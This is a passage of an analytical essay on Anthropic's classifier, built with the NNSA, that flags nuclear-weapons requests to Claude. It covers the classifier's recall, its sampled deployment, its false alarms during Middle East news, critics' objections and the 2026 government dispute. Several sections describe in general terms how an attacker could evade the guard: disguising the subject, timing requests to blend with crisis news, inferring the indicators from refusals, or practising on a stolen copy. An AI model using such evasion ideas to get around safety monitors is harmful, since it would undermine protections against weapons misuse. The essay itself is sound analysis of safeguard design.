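Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the classifier missed, so the test shows that the guard can catch an attack in real use but not how often. The test was also easier in one respect, because the red-teamers didn't know about the guard and had no reason to disguise the subject, as someone who suspected it was there would. The paid attackers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* knew they were facing a guard, which made that test harder. A developer needs both kinds of test, because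 informed attackers find the guard's weaknesses and uninformed ones show whether it works in ordinary use.

A guard can also miss a conversation simply because it never reads it. Anthropic put the classifier to work as an experiment on a percentage of Claude's traffic, without giving the percentage. If it read one conversation in ten, its recall across all traffic would be

0.10 × 0.948 ≈ 9.5 percent

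Someone who asked one dangerous question would then probably go unnoticed, but 20 dangerous conversations would have about an 86 percent chance of triggering at least one flag, assuming each was equally likely to be read and caught. Checking a sample can therefore be a reasonable way to find persistent users, who are probably the more dangerous ones, but it can't stop a single answer from getting out.

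### False alarms about the Middle East

In real use, the classifier raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about the news, when events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic didn't name the events, but they probably included the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

A second check, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A question about how much enriched uranium a country needs for a bomb might look suspicious by itself, but it looks like curiosity about the news when fifty similar questions are asked on the day of an airstrike. The second check worked because it had information that the first one lacked. A stricter classifier that still read conversations one at a time might have repeated the same errors.

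Reviewing conversations together could also miss a real attempt to get weapons information during a crisis, because it could pass as one more question about the news. An attacker might deliberately choose that moment. The reviewer would need to look at what else the account had asked, as well as what everyone else was asking that week.

The episode also gives reason to doubt the upper limit of about 4 percent on false alarms. That calculation assumes that harmless conversations resemble the ones in the test, but a war suddenly changes what people ask about. A developer could prepare by testing the guard on questions that harmless users asked during past crises, when thousands of them became interested in the same dangerous subject.

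Anthropic says that real traffic was more complex and surprising than its test data but that the classifier still performed well. Anthropic did not report recall or a false positive rate for real use. The false positive rate would be fairly easy to estimate by reviewing a sample of conversations, but recall would be much harder because someone would have to find the dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

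### What Claude and its guard knew

The NNSA classifier is only a partial example of a guard with hazard knowledge monitoring a generator without it, because Anthropic didn't show that Claude lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons. Its announcement doesn't mention removing nuclear subjects from Claude's training data. Anthropic ran a separate filtering experiment, but that doesn't show that it filtered the Claude models the classifier monitored. Anyone who got past the classifier could therefore obtain whatever nuclear weapons knowledge Claude had.

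The classifier didn't contain much hazard knowledge either. Its developers worked from warning signs that the NNSA was willing to share, and the underlying knowledge stayed inside the government. A thief who stole the classifier could practice evading it and might work out some of the warning signs, but wouldn't get a weapon design. The classifier is probably less precise as a result, because some distinctions between a harmless question and a dangerous one may depend on facts the agency didn't share.

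Claude presumably never trained on most weapons secrets, since the government keeps them off the open internet. This offers less protection if a model can work out what is missing. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, discuss this danger for nuclear power plants and other civilian sites. Regulatory applications, environmental studies and court records contain more public detail about these sites than most people can make sense of. The experts they consulted worried that a model could combine these documents, as the mosaic theory describes, to find weak points and even fill in redacted passages.

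### Objections from nuclear specialists and AI critics

Case Lackner and Kara, in a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also give a reason to doubt that weapons knowledge is the right thing to guard. They think a terrorist group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information. Its main obstacle would be getting enough uranium or plutonium, which governments keep in heavily protected facilities. On this view, the most urgent task is to keep AI models from helping someone break into or sabotage such a facility, and developers can make progress on that without discussing how weapons work.

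If they're right, a classifier for conversations about weapons development covers only part of the danger. Someone planning a theft could ask about alarm systems, delivery schedules or how to write a convincing email to a security manager without mentioning anything nuclear. But the argument applies mainly to terrorists. A government with its own uranium and reactors has less trouble getting material, so design information could save it more time, as the Energy Department argued about the old bomb designs in the archives.

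The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) raises different objections. It is mainly about companies that want to use AI to write licensing documents for nuclear plants, but some of its arguments also apply to a guard. It argues that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would absorb it, so outsiders might be able to extract it.

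The arrangement with the NNSA answers much of both objections. Government experts decided what counted as dangerous, checked the labels, and kept the secrets from the company. The objections would become much stronger if the agency trained the guard on Restricted Data to improve it, because anyone who obtained the guard might get the data too.

AI Now also argues that attackers can always find a way around a model's safeguards. That may be true in principle, but the time and skill an attack requires still matter, especially if the developer can spot repeated attempts and close the account. The argument applies more strongly to Claude than to a generator that lacks the hazard knowledge, because an attacker who gets past Claude's safeguards may get a useful answer.

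The report also warns that people who check an AI system's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. The NNSA's experts reviewed prompts for which Anthropic already had expected labels and classifier scores. If the experts could see these before deciding, they may have agreed too readily in doubtful cases. The agency could avoid this by having two experts label each prompt independently, without seeing Anthropic's labels or scores, and comparing the results afterward. The share of prompts on which the two experts disagreed would also be useful to know, since a classifier can hardly be expected to do better than the people who define the right answer.

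### Use by other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that any developer could build a similar guard with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

The software may be easy to copy, but each developer would presumably want its own test prompts checked by government nuclear weapons experts, whose number and time are limited. If the shared list of indicators omits a danger, every company that uses it may miss that danger. An attacker who works out the list from one company's refusals also has a head start on the rest. Developers could reduce this risk by each adding their own tests.

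By January 2026 the industry was still discussing which nuclear safeguards it needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) lists keyword-flagging classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work as an example. It lists removing information from models as another, but calls the effectiveness of data filtering an open research question. It doesn't report whether any other Forum member had adopted the NNSA classifier.

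The Forum says secrecy makes this work hard for a private company because, without realistic information about threats and weak points, developers struggle to design good tests or decide how much risk is too much. It also thinks harmful knowledge is harder to isolate in nuclear security than in biology or chemistry, because so much depends on the defenses of a particular site. It proposes that nuclear experts describe credible threats while keeping the sensitive details to themselves, much as the NNSA did.

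The public may not learn whether a company has adopted the classifier, or has tried it and found that it worked badly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the group publishes material on the subject only after careful expert review, because publishing could spread dangerous information or draw attention to a weakness.

### The government's break with Anthropic

The partnership depended on good relations between the company and the government, which collapsed in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use it for domestic mass surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement. On February 27 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

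The order also covered the weapons laboratories. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. Agencies had six months to phase out the technology.

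It isn't obvious that the order covered the classifier. The government was giving up Anthropic's products, but in this project the agency had supplied expertise to the company. Anthropic could also keep running the classifier it already had. It would need the NNSA's help to update it, however, because only the NNSA can say whether a new type of question is dangerous or an old indicator has become harmless. If the agency's experts stop taking part, the classifier will keep working but slowly go out of date, and its daily output would not show this. A company that relies on one government for its hazard knowledge should probably have a written agreement on who will keep the indicators current during an unrelated dispute.

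### A cloud for nuclear secrets

In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud computing system, built with Amazon Web Services, for secret nuclear weapons data. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud system with agency-wide approval to process Secret Restricted Data. It connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites and gives them shared tools for design, simulation and data analysis. It will also support the agency's part in the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI.

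The new system makes it much easier for a designer at one site to notice a danger at another than it was for Segrè under Groves's rules. It could also let one insider reach far more than one site's secrets, as Manning did on the military's network, unless the NNSA limits what each person can open and copy. The agency says the system maintains boundaries between users but gives no details.

Its announcement mentions neither Anthropic nor the classifier, so any connection is speculative. But a secure system with enough computing power to run AI models would be a good place to test a guard against real secrets. The agency could also train a second, more knowledgeable guard there and compare it with the public one. If the second guard caught many more dangerous prompts, the NNSA would know how much protection the public version loses by relying only on warning signs. The second guard would have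 to stay on that system, since it would be a nuclear secret too.
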